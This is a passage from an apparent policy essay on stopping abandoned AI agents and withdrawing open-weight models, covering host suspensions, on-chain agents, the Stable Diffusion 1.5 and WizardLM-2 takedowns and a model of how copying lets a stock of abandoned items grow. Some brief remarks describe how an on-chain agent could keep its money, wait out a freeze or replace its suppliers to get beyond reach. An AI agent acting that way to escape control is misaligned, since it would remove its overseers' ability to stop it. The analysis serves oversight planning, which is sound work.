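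| Website where the agent acts | Suspend the agent's account | Its actions on that site | Its actions everywhere else |

The right choice depends on how the agent does harm. Freezing a card would not have stopped the pump manufacturer's agent, because the supplier sent invoices and the accounts department paid them. The supplier could have stopped the orders by cancelling one key. If an agent posts insults from a private computer, the website can act at once, but the model provider may need time to work out which customer is involved.

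A host can easily stop the wrong agent. Someone might report a competitor's trading agent as orphaned to get it switched off for a day. An agent that seems abandoned may belong to someone in hospital. The host should start with steps it can undo. As soon as it gets a credible report, it could block the agent's payments and messages to strangers and contact the deployer. If no one answers within a few days, it could suspend the agent completely. It should delete nothing for several months. Norway similarly retrieves nets first and finds their owners afterwards.

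Suspension also gives deployers who have forgotten about an agent a reason to come forward. A company that finds its agent has stopped will call the host, which can then require a named owner before restarting it.

### Agents without an ordinary host

On-chain agents leave fewer places to intervene. No bank holds the agent's wallet, and once someone has put a program on a blockchain, even its author may be unable to withdraw it. Hu and Fangting illustrate this with The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In 2016 an attacker drained tens of millions of dollars from it. To undo this, most of the people who kept Ethereum running had to adopt new software that moved the money back, a step called a hard fork. Some refused, and their version of the network still exists as Ethereum Classic. A network would probably not accept such a split to stop one abandoned agent.

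Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the companies around the blockchain. Trading websites could stop listing the agent's tokens. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, could freeze the agent's balance. Oracles, which supply blockchain programs with outside facts such as prices, could stop serving the agent. Hu and Fangting compare these measures to quarantine because they isolate the agent without destroying it.

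Each of these measures has gaps. A stablecoin company can freeze only its own tokens, so an agent that holds ether, Ethereum's own currency, keeps its money. An agent could also wait out a freeze.

However, existing on-chain agents are easier to stop than this suggests. Spore.fun's agents, for example, depended on X and on machines that somebody owned. An agent would have to replace these suppliers too before it was out of reach.

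### Taking down a model

The host of an open-weight model is usually a site that offers the file for download, and it can only remove the page. Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a public reason. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher had found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset that supplied the model's training images. He recommended that, where possible, sites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked added safeguards.

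After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, users soon put a copy back under a new account, with a note that it was a mirror and had no connection with the company. A university group's closely related version 1.4 stayed online, as did many models retrained from 1.5. Nobody knows how many private copies remained.

Withdrawing a model quickly doesn't ensure that it becomes unavailable. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded it, and copies soon appeared on other pages. It remained as easy to get as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been public for nearly two years before it was withdrawn.

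A takedown still makes a model harder for newcomers to find, and some product owners will notice the broken link and realize that something has changed. Sites could also use the file's hash to block exact copies. These measures slow the model's spread but don't remove it from the computers it is already on.

Removing a model from products is a separate job that only the companies using it can do. The Republican chairs of two US House committees have published a report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

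Developers still release new versions of the models in the report, so the models are not abandoned, but removing them would raise the same difficulties. A company has to find every product that uses the model, including those where a supplier built it in under another name, then choose a replacement, retrain it on the company's own data and test it. The chairs are arguing for restrictions, so they have a reason to stress how hard removal would be. "Years" seems plausible for a bank or a power company but too long for a firm that can switch models by changing one setting.

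The proposed ban would also leave every copy of the files in place, but it would make certain customers refuse products that contain them. Such a ban may be the most practical form of retrieval for unmaintained models too, because a government can check what its contractors use more easily than what people keep on their laptops.

### When abandoned things can be copied

The earlier stock model leaves out copying, so it fits neither PlugX nor open-weight models. Let g now stand for the copying rate, the number of new abandoned copies that each existing one produces in a year. The stock S then changes over the year by

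LN − (d + r − g)S

where LN is the number of items newly lost, d is the share that stops working unaided and r is the share that people retrieve. The stock levels off at

S = LN / (d + r − g)

but only if g is smaller than d + r. If copying is as fast as decay and retrieval together, or faster, the stock never settles.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that owners lose 200 items a year, 20% of abandoned items stop working and people retrieve 10%.

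| Copying rate g | Stock after 10 years | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 648 | 667 |
| 0.25 | 1,605 | 4,000 |
| 0.35 | 2,516 | Nowhere, it grows without limit |

After ten years the last two cases still look fairly similar, though one is approaching a ceiling and the other has none. A regulator who only counted the stock could not easily tell them apart. It would be more useful to measure how quickly people copy the items and how quickly they stop using them.

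Retrieval also has a much larger effect when copying is nearly fast enough to escape control. Raising r from 10% to 15% reduces the settled stock from 667 to 571 if nothing is copied, but from 4,000 to 2,000 if g is 0.25. In the second case, crews eventually have less to do, because they retrieve 300 items a year (15% of 2,000) instead of 400 (10% of 4,000). With g at 0.35, retrieving 15% a year would still not stop the growth.

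Reducing g by a given amount has the same effect on the settled stock as raising r by that amount, and for models, reducing g is usually easier. A takedown mostly works by reducing g, because it makes new copies harder to obtain. An end-of-support notice also reduces g when it persuades a company to build its next product on something else.

No real stock grows forever. Copying slows once most people who want a model have it, and a worm eventually runs out of vulnerable computers. The formula is most useful early on, when few copies exist and keeping g below d + r is still possible.
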